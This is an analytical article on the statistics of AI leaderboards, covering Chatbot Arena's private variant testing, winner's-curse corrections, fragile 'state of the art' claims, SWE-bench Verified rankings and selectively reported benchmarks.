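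Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By 2025 the site had collected about three million votes. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

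A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to chess and other games. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It converts each strength into a rating, 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β, so one unit of β equals about 174 points. A model with a 10-point lead over another should win 51.4 percent of their battles, rising to 64 percent with a 100-point lead and 91 percent with a 400-point lead. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models have never met in a battle. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76 percent of the time.

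A rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. To account for this uncertainty, the Arena defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

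Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and a version of one of them, Maverick, ranked near the top of the Arena. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model. The Decoder reported that after complaints from users, Meta acknowledged having entered a chatbot optimised for the benchmark. The released version scored much lower when Meta submitted it. More votes would not have exposed the problem, because the high rating could be accurate for the listed variant.

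Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on the Arena before the release. Their whole study combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

The count of private variants came from a much smaller sample. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, using a script that asked each anonymous model which model it was and who had trained it. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, the researchers found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. On a separate leaderboard for questions about images, they found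 another 16 from Meta.

A model's replies about its identity are imperfect evidence of who trained it. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four or fewer replies each, and the replies that the paper quotes from those seven models give the name Llama but not the developer. Other companies also build on Llama, including Nvidia, which was testing a model whose replies gave the name Llama Nemotron. Still, the other 20 attributions rest on eight or more replies each, and the operators did not dispute the total when they responded to the paper.

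The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not show that Meta had published the highest of 27, or how much it had gained. In the abstract of its conference version, *The Leaderboard Illusion* states only that one unnamed provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

Other evidence is circumstantial. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that a company could top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it was testing several variants in parallel.

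### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues lacked the real scores, so they simulated the effect of choosing the best variant. For each family size from 1 to 50, they drew the variants' true ratings from a normal distribution centred on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the highest ratings over 100 repetitions.

The paper gives two incompatible estimates of the gain. In the main text, testing ten variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, but in the appendix, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The larger figure is left over from the paper's first version, and the smaller one comes from the revised simulation of May 2025. No experiment produced the 100-point figure, although The Decoder reported it as the result of controlled experiments with near-identical variants.

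LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and that this spread determined the result. Both objections are correct. The best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires true ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. Neither version of the simulation used Arena data to set the spread.

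The appendix also separates the two sources of the gain. The observed rating of variant k is

observed rating = μ + δ_k + ε_k

where μ is the family's average, δ_k is how much better or worse the variant really is, and ε_k is the luck of its votes. With 3,000 votes, ε_k has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, where every δ_k is zero, the authors calculate a gain of 17.7 points. For 50 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, they calculate about 56.

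These figures are somewhat too high because they come from multiplying the standard deviation by √(2 ln N), an approximation that suits very large N. For N = 50 it gives 2.80, while the correct value is about 2.25. The table uses the correct values, with 3,000 votes per variant. Its last column shows how much of the gain in the third column comes from lucky votes.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 | Part of that gain due to luck |
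|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 4 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The operators estimate the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table for equally good variants. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck raises the best score, but they disagree about whether to count real differences between variants as a distortion.

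### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling the operators that they were identical. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

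LMArena answered that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It gave the ratings as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, the latter with margins of 18 and 22. If these are 95 percent intervals, the 17-point gap in the paper has a standard error of about 17 points, so one would expect a gap of that size from two equally good models.

The intervals do overlap, but this does not answer the criticism. Singh and colleagues knew that the copies were equally good, and wanted to show that a provider could publish the higher of two scores that differed only by luck. Overlapping intervals are a sign of the noise that makes this possible. The overlap does matter for the size of the advantage, because the Arena's ranks allow for uncertainty, and the operators saw no evidence that the two copies would have ranked differently. A provider that published the higher score would also gain, on average, only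 half of the gap, about 8 or 9 points, over one that submitted a single copy and published its score.

The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to luck. If they received about as many votes as the small ones, the gap is a little more than two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. However, one pair of models is little evidence of how much variants usually differ. The researchers limited the first test to two copies because each additional copy would have used up volunteers' votes.

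### Lucky variants and better variants

The operators argued that luck disappears as new users vote. This is right when the variants are equally good, because the whole gain from publishing the best score is then a winner's curse. Singh and colleagues' own formula gives the same result.

When variants really differ, most of the gain from choosing the best one remains. In the table's example with 27 variants, the winner's rating is 42 points above the family average. Only about 4 of those points come from luck, and new voters would confirm the other 38. Singh and colleagues call this remainder a selection bias that does not vanish, but strictly speaking the rating is not biased, because Arena voters do prefer the chosen variant by about that much.

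LMArena had a good argument when it wrote that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Every developer has to choose one version for release, and the preferences of real users are a reasonable guide. Someone who wants to know which released model Arena voters like best is no worse off if the company tried 27 versions first.

Companies use the leaderboard to suggest that their model is better in general, but a variant chosen for its Arena rating may have little advantage elsewhere. If the correlation between the variants' true Arena ratings and their usefulness for another task were 0.3, the best of 27 variants would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on the Arena but only about 0.6 above average on the other task. With a correlation of zero, it would be no better at that task than an average variant.

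Testing several variants can also distort comparisons between companies. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one company a slightly weaker family of models and let it test several of them, while a company with a stronger family submitted only one. The first company could rank higher. Its published model did please voters more, but the ranking was misleading about which company had built the better family.

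Whether all companies had an equal chance depends partly on who knew the rules. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere's researchers wrote that they had learned of the practice only in conversations with the operators that began in November 2024. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

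### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Private testing also gives companies data. When the Arena sends a visitor's prompt to a model on a company's own servers, the company can keep the prompt. Companies whose models run elsewhere had to rely on public data or ask for 20 percent of the conversations involving their models. Cohere received 5.9 percent of the prompts when it had one variant on the Arena and 19.4 percent when it had three.

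Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent and a further 41 models with fully open licences 8.9 percent. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of its data, not the roughly 9 percent in the paper. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open", because the paper's 9 percent covers only the models with fully open licences. Including the open-weight models raises Singh and colleagues' figure to 38.6 percent.

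Part of the imbalance arose because the Arena showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34 percent of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the small company Reka. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference because they come from samples of only 100 to 152 battles, and the OpenAI peak came one day after the date in the model's name. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

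The data are useful because prompts recur. Among the conversations that reached Cohere, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using an LLM judge instead of human voters.

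| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The abstract describes the largest improvement as a relative gain of up to 112 percent, a rise of 26 percentage points in the win rate. LMArena replied that a fixed test with an automatic judge does not show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard scores correlate strongly with Arena ratings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise both by the same amount. The experiment gives good evidence that the training helped with Arena-style prompts but not with MMLU, and weaker evidence about how many rating points a company could gain.

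In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Chatbot Arena's operators called it positive if testing and data helped models suit the preferences of millions of people. As with the choice between variants, new Arena votes cannot show whether the operators are right, because a model trained on Arena prompts will keep winning those votes. Only tests with different users or tasks can show whether the improvement extends beyond Arena.

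The Arena also stopped showing many older models. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in ten battles or fewer on average, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80 percent of proprietary models and almost 90 percent of open ones. Retiring models can distort ratings because the prompts change. The share of English prompts fell from over 80 percent in 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating based on an older mix of tasks.

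To illustrate the effect of retiring models, Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the tasks gradually changed. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking changed completely. However, they had given the models sharply different strengths, with one model beating another 90 percent of the time on the first type of task and 20 percent on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't establish whether this has happened in the Arena.

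### The policy of April 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows every provider to test several variants before release if the system has capacity. Arena gives each unreleased model an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the provider withdraws it sooner, and shares the result privately. For a public model, the provider cannot stop the test once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score.

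If a company releases a model after testing it privately, the Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only for models from companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The new rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

Fresh votes remove less of the winner's luck if the Arena also keeps the old votes. If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the winner's rating will be about 13 points too high on average. If the Arena then adds 2,000 fresh votes and keeps the old ones, the old votes make up 60 percent of the total, and the rating is still about 8 points too high on average. After 27,000 fresh votes, the excess is about 1 point. Calculating the rating from the fresh votes alone would eliminate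 the excess, but 2,000 votes would leave a standard error of nearly 8 points. The policy does not specify which method the Arena uses. The initial excess can also be larger. With the minimum of 1,000 votes per variant, luck alone would add about 22 points to the best of 27.

A separate rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. A company may have a model listed before its general release if it publicly promises access within two weeks of the score and confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Collecting new votes on the listed version would not have solved the problem, because the votes did not cause the error.

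Neither rule affects the advantage a company gains by testing many variants and choosing the one that voters really prefer. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require companies to disclose that number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every private score to be published permanently. With all the scores, readers could at least see how many variants a company had tried and how much their scores differed.

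Arena did adopt some related proposals, including a public list of retired models. It also now weights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings. But a model that no longer appears gets no votes on new kinds of prompts, and weighting cannot supply them.

Providers may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the visitor's text. A company could therefore adapt a model's style to Arena voters without changing the model, and someone who uses it with other instructions might get different answers. The Arena also shares conversations from private tests with the company that ran them to help it improve its models, so a company that tests more variants still collects more data.

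### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Companies need not disclose how many variants they tried, so readers cannot calculate the expected gain and subtract it from a published score. In September 2026, Yang and Chen proposed calculating instead how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead over a particular rival stopped being convincing. Psychologists have a similar method for estimating how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn a published finding.

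The calculation begins with the assumption that none of the company's variants is truly better than the rival. Under that assumption, a large lead is most likely to arise by chance if all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of them leads by more than m is then

average over G of 1 − [Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))]^k

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two variants, and m is measured in units of a single score's standard error. G is the luck that all the leads share, including the rival's luck. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. For a fixed G, the expression in square brackets is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the chance that all k leads do.

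Yang and Chen then find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5 percent. Outsiders don't know ρ either, so Yang and Chen repeat the calculation for different values of ρ and draw a curve. If the curve shows 17 variants at a correlation of 0.56, the lead would still count as significant after 17 hidden attempts, provided every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the company tested.

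They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using Meta's 27 variants as a reference number even though Meta had tested them on a different platform. Only three leads on the leaderboard's first version were significant to begin with, so hidden selection could change very few verdicts. The table shows those three leads and two from the second version, all in standard errors. The simple correction divides the 5 percent threshold by 27 and needs no assumption about correlation.

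| Leaderboard version and rank | Lead in standard errors | Significant without correction | After the simple correction | With correlation of at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, rank 1 | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| First, rank 2 | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Method does not apply |
| First, rank 3 | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Second, rank 1 | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Second, rank 4 | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

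Whether the first version's top model keeps its lead depends most on the hidden number. At a correlation of 0.56, the lead would hold with five variants under every form of the calculation, but not with 20. To hold with 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. In the 12 public model families that Yang and Chen examined on the same benchmarks, the lowest correlation within each family was at most 0.79. Models in a private family could be more closely correlated, but outsiders cannot check.

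Variants of a model should have less correlated scores on the Arena than on a benchmark where they all answer the same questions, because they receive votes in different battles. Yang and Chen fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 135,632 public battles between 52 models and found correlations close to zero between the ratings of models from the same provider. Picking the best of several Arena variants should therefore raise a company's score by nearly as much as if the variants' scores were independent.

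In the same data, the top model's lead of 2.47 standard errors was significant before a correction for 27 variants but not after it. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after the correction. The experimental Llama 4 variant was among the top ten, but its lead of 1.0 standard errors was not significant even before correction. Yang and Chen present these results as an illustration because they did not reproduce the Arena's full procedure.

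The method also assumes that the company settled on its candidates before seeing any results. A company breaks this assumption if it studies the votes for one variant and trains the next in response, and the Arena makes this easy by sharing conversations from private tests. Yang and Chen therefore recommend that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the company chose them before it received feedback. Alternatively, operators can score the chosen model on independent data, as the Arena does when it collects fresh votes.

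## "State of the art" claims: which tasks and datasets decide the winner

Which model ranks first can depend on which tasks are averaged, even if the developer has published every result. Suppose model A scores 70 on each of four tasks and 90 on a fifth, while model B scores 72 on each of the four and 75 on the fifth. A has the higher average, 74.0 against 72.6, so its developer could call it "state of the art", the field's usual phrase for the best result so far. But B scores higher on four of the five tasks, and would lead by 72 to 70 if the fifth were left out.

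Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched for the phrase "state of the art" in the abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences. In 2025, the share containing it ranged from 20 percent at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, to 41 percent at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Some of those papers may use the phrase about other people's models, so these figures only roughly indicate how many make the claim themselves. Oh argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than a higher average. They may also expect the lead to be large enough to matter, to hold on most tasks, and to survive small changes in the set of tasks.

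### Three checks on a lead

Oh turns each of these expectations into a calculation. Let δ_i be the winner's score on task i minus the loser's, and let k be the number of tasks. Then

effect size = (mean of the δ_i) / (standard deviation of the δ_i)

win rate = (number of tasks with δ_i > 0) / k

breakdown point = (smallest number of tasks whose removal ends the winner's lead) / k

To find the breakdown point, one removes tasks in order, starting with the winner's best. Oh calls a lead fragile if the effect size is at most 0.2, the win rate at most 0.6, or the breakdown point at most 0.2. An effect size of 0.2 means that the average lead is a fifth of its typical variation between tasks. (The paper describes such a lead as slightly larger than that variation, which is a mistake.)

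In the example, A's differences are −2 on four tasks and +15 on the fifth, with a mean of 1.4. The win rate is 0.2, far below the threshold. The breakdown point is also 0.2. This fails under Oh's formula but would pass under the appendix's wording, which counts only values below 0.2 as fragile.

Oh does not specify whether to divide the sum of squared deviations by k or k − 1, and the choice changes the effect size. Dividing by k gives a standard deviation of 6.8 and an effect size of 0.206, which narrowly passes. Dividing by k − 1, as many programs do, gives 7.6 and 0.184, which narrowly fails. The low win rate settles the verdict here either way.

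### Results on ten leaderboards

Oh applied the checks to 2025 snapshots of ten public leaderboards. On eight of them, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models (190 pairs). The other two had only 14 usable models each (91 pairs). The table gives the share of pairs that failed each check and the share with a statistically significant difference (p < .05) under the Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired scores.

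| Leaderboard | Tasks or datasets | Small effect | Low win rate | Low breakdown point | Failed at least one | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 9% |
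| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, regression (data tables) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% | 38% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

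Oh's headline result is that 52 percent of the comparisons, pooled over all ten leaderboards, failed at least one check. The share is only 42 percent on the two leaderboards for language models, and the forecasting and tabular data leaderboards raise the total. In those fields, a benchmark combines very different datasets, and no single method does best on all of them. The last two rows differ only in the metric. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so a single unusual dataset can dominate the average.

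The top models on HELM MMLU, Stanford's standardised version of the benchmark, were harder to separate than the field as a whole. Among the top ten models, 24 of the 45 pairs (53 percent) failed at least one check. The share fell to 39 percent for the top 20 and 20 percent for the top 60, partly because a wider ranking includes more pairs with large gaps, which raise all three measures. But developers claim the state of the art at the top of the table, where the first two models were 0.07 percentage points apart.

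A model that fails a check may still have a reliable lead. On HELM MMLU, 75 percent of model pairs differed significantly but only 61 percent passed all three checks, so at least 14 percent had a significant difference that Oh classes as fragile. On the speech leaderboard, 54 percent of pairs passed all the checks but only 9 percent differed significantly. With eight datasets, a lead can look consistent by chance. The checks describe how evenly a lead is spread over the benchmark's tasks, and a separate test is needed to show whether the lead would recur on other tasks.

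The same distinction affects Oh's argument that adding tasks does not help. When Oh sampled between 7 and 57 of the MMLU subjects, the share of fragile pairs stayed between 30 and 41 percent. But all three measures are ratios that do not tend to rise with the number of tasks. If the true effect size is 0.3, the average lead grows from about 0.8 standard errors with 7 subjects to 2.3 with 57, so the evidence for a real difference becomes much stronger even though the effect size does not change.

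### Are the checks too strict?

Oh gives three replies to this criticism. First, the thresholds are lenient compared with earlier work. Bouthillier and colleagues, for example, recommended in 2021 that a method should beat its rival at least 75 percent of the time to be called superior. Second, the checks detect different weaknesses, so a high total doesn't come from one strict rule. Third, changing the thresholds has little effect on the results. When the required win rate is lowered from 60 to 50 percent, between 35 and 75 percent of pairs are still fragile on every leaderboard.

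The first reply works better for effect size and win rate than for the breakdown point. If the differences between two models follow a bell curve over many tasks, a lead survives removing the winner's best fifth of tasks only if its effect size is at least about 0.35. The breakdown check is therefore the strictest of the three, and it produced the most failures on eight of the ten leaderboards. Oh also overstates the third reply in one place, claiming that the fragile share is above 50 percent on all ten benchmarks even under the most lenient threshold, when it is below 50 percent on four of them under the default thresholds.

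Oh recommends that an author with a narrow or uneven lead write that the model "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate and effect size. Oh does not propose that publication depend on passing the checks. Oh accepts that an average helps people find good models, but points out that someone choosing a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score could get one that is weak in chemistry. A win rate can also mislead, because if the fifth task in the example is the one a buyer needs, A is the better choice by 15 points despite its low win rate.

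### The benchmark lottery

The argument that the choice of tasks decides the winner goes back to Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021). *The Benchmark Lottery* uses its title term for the many factors besides a method's quality that can make it look superior. A method has to suit the tasks the field happens to have accepted as standard, and it has to appear when researchers are paying attention to them.

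"The Benchmark Lottery" used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, as its main example. It recalculated the average scores of 55 models for each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the selection. For the top three or top five models, the 70 selections produced almost 60 different orders.

The models in this example were unusually alike. Most were variants of the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and came from an experiment by Narang and colleagues. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, notes that most of the changes tested in that experiment brought no improvement. Small differences will often change the winner among 55 nearly equal models, so the result is weak evidence of how often a clearly better model would lose first place.

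Dehghani and colleagues also argued that averaging involves a value judgement, because a poor result on one task lowers the total, which favours well-rounded models over specialists. But averaging can also favour specialists, as in the opening example, where a model with one very high score can beat a more consistent rival. Which kind of model benefits depends on how widely the scores on each task vary.

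Where a field has no agreed benchmarks, researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. Dehghani and colleagues called this "rigging the lottery" and gave recommender systems and reinforcement learning as examples. Oh cites later work by Roque and colleagues on forecasting, in which the choice of datasets alone could make a large share of methods look best in their class.

### Luck among the leaders of SWE-bench Verified

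Public leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified fix the tasks in advance, so nobody can pick favourable ones, but their top scores are still subject to the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues built a method for correcting the top score and showing how uncertain the ranking is. They estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score of 79.2 percent.

The February 2026 snapshot has 173 entries, each combining a language model with agent software that lets it work on a code repository. The two leading entries both used Claude 4.5 Opus, with different agent software. Another entry with Claude 4.5 Opus solved 12 fewer tasks, so the ranking doesn't depend on the language model alone.

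The method is a form of bootstrap, a technique that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data at hand:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per task and one column per entry.
2. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, allowing repeats. Each row stays whole, so every entry faces the same tasks.
3. Rank all the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. This measures how much the draw flattered the winner.
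5. Repeat the draw 5,000 times and average the excess.
6. Scale the average down, because scores on fewer tasks contain more noise, and subtract the result from the published score.

With m tasks drawn out of N, the correction is

√(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − same entry's score on all N tasks)

The calculation gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place and also works for lower places. Because two entries shared the lead, Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90 points and an adjusted score of 78.3 percent.

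The method draws fewer than 500 tasks because of near-ties. If two entries are equally good, the gap between their published scores is luck, but an ordinary bootstrap would treat it as real. Smaller draws vary enough to hide such gaps, but they can also hide real differences. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 50 and 60 percent, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, yet the method subtracted 0.18.

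The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4 percent. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range covering the middle 80 percent of its ranks across the draws, which for both leaders is first to sixth. They then add entries to the top tier in leaderboard order as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one rank, which gives a top tier of thirteen entries.

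That number depends on the method. The top tier grew to 24 entries with ranges covering 95 percent of the draws, and to 29 with ranges covering 99 percent. The 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories, and when Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one repository vary together, the tier shrank to four. The score correction for first place changed less under that assumption, coming to 1.16 points, but it depends on the size of the draws and rose to 1.91 points with draws of 12 tasks. The researchers had chosen their main draw size before seeing the results, and it gave the smallest correction of the six sizes they compared.

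They applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction for first place exceeded one point on seven of them, and the top tier contained more than one entry on 12. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
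| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The mathematics behind the correction assumes that tasks are independent draws from one large population and that entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between groups. The researchers call this an idealisation. They tested the method on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each entry's true ability. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it.

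The method does not account for random variation between runs, and it cannot detect entries trained on the tasks or developers who submitted only their best attempt. Each of these could make the true overstatement larger than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues also used the correction to judge progress, and found that it was larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. This comparison is a useful warning, but it is rough because the correction applies to the leaders of February 2026, and each earlier record holder had presumably been lucky too. If the old and new records are inflated by similar amounts, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the inflation. A better test of a new record would compare the two entries task by task.

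Adding tasks would reduce the expected overstatement only slowly: a leaderboard like this one would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the overstatement down to half a point, and about 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point.

### Benchmarks missing from model releases

A developer announcing a new model has more freedom than an entrant on a public leaderboard, because the developer chooses which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the difference between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten most favourable. On those ten, its model will on average lead by about 2.3 points and win about nine. The lead would normally pass all three of Oh's checks, since they can only be applied to published results.

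Published results are sparse. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3 percent of the possible combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. By comparison, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had filled 64 percent of its own table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks.

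A model may have no score on a benchmark because the benchmark is newer than the model, too expensive to run, or unsuited to it, so an empty cell does not prove that anyone hid a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the benchmarks on which Indian models had their best results. There is a good reason to drop MMLU, since the strongest models score above 90 percent on it and it no longer separates them well. But the paper also lists cost and marketing as possible explanations for a missing score. Whatever the reason, readers cannot compare the Indian models with the leaders on those tests.

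*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. It found that 35 percent reported no multilingual benchmark and 87 percent reported no analysis of whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Developers of open-weight models disclosed more than developers of closed ones, with average scores of 2.47 and 0.75 on a five-point scale. These omissions don't show that developers ran the missing tests and disliked the results.

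There is stronger evidence of selection in a few cases. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which shows that a company can test far more than it publishes, although the unpublished scores remain unknown. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, acknowledged that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Choosing a favourable model for each test is a different practice from leaving tests out.

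*The Benchmark Trap* also describes how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that it had helped to fund. OpenAI and the benchmark's developer had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers had good reason to want to know these facts, but they are not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or withheld a score.

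The charge that developers publish only the benchmarks on which their models do well is plausible but rests mostly on suspicion. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) makes this charge, citing earlier papers, and gives the example of a Google Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8 percent on MMLU and outside researchers reported 65.2 percent. Since Google published its MMLU result, the example shows a disagreement over measurement, not a hidden result, and differences in prompts or scoring could explain it.

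Testing the charge properly would require running the missing benchmarks and checking whether models do worse on them than their published scores would predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' general capability from many benchmarks at once. As a related check, it repeats its estimates with benchmarks that AI companies optimise for and with others that they do not. It also reports that its results are sensitive to which benchmarks it includes.

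Developers' choices can even shape benchmark audits. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected part of its sample from five companies' release reports, keeping benchmarks that at least two of the companies had used. The rationale was that several developers would independently choose a benchmark only if it was important evidence of capability. This rule finds influential benchmarks, but it would miss a test if every company's model did badly on it and none of them published the result.

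### Combining the scores that exist

Lin and Lin propose a way to compare models despite the gaps. They estimate an ability θ for each model, and for each benchmark a curve that links ability to the expected score:

expected score = Φ(a × (θ − b))

Here b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model tested only on hard benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as one tested only on easy ones.

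Lin and Lin also limit the influence of near-duplicate benchmarks. If a collection contains five coding benchmarks and one on law, a plain average favours models that are good at coding. To correct for this, they measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are and divide each benchmark's weight by its total similarity to its neighbours and itself. Five copies of one benchmark, with no other neighbours, would each get a fifth of the weight a single copy would get. In a test with four added copies, models moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 when every benchmark counted equally.

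The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models with a reported score on the original also had reported scores on the copies. For a model with a score on the original alone, that ability then received a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks on which it had reported scores.

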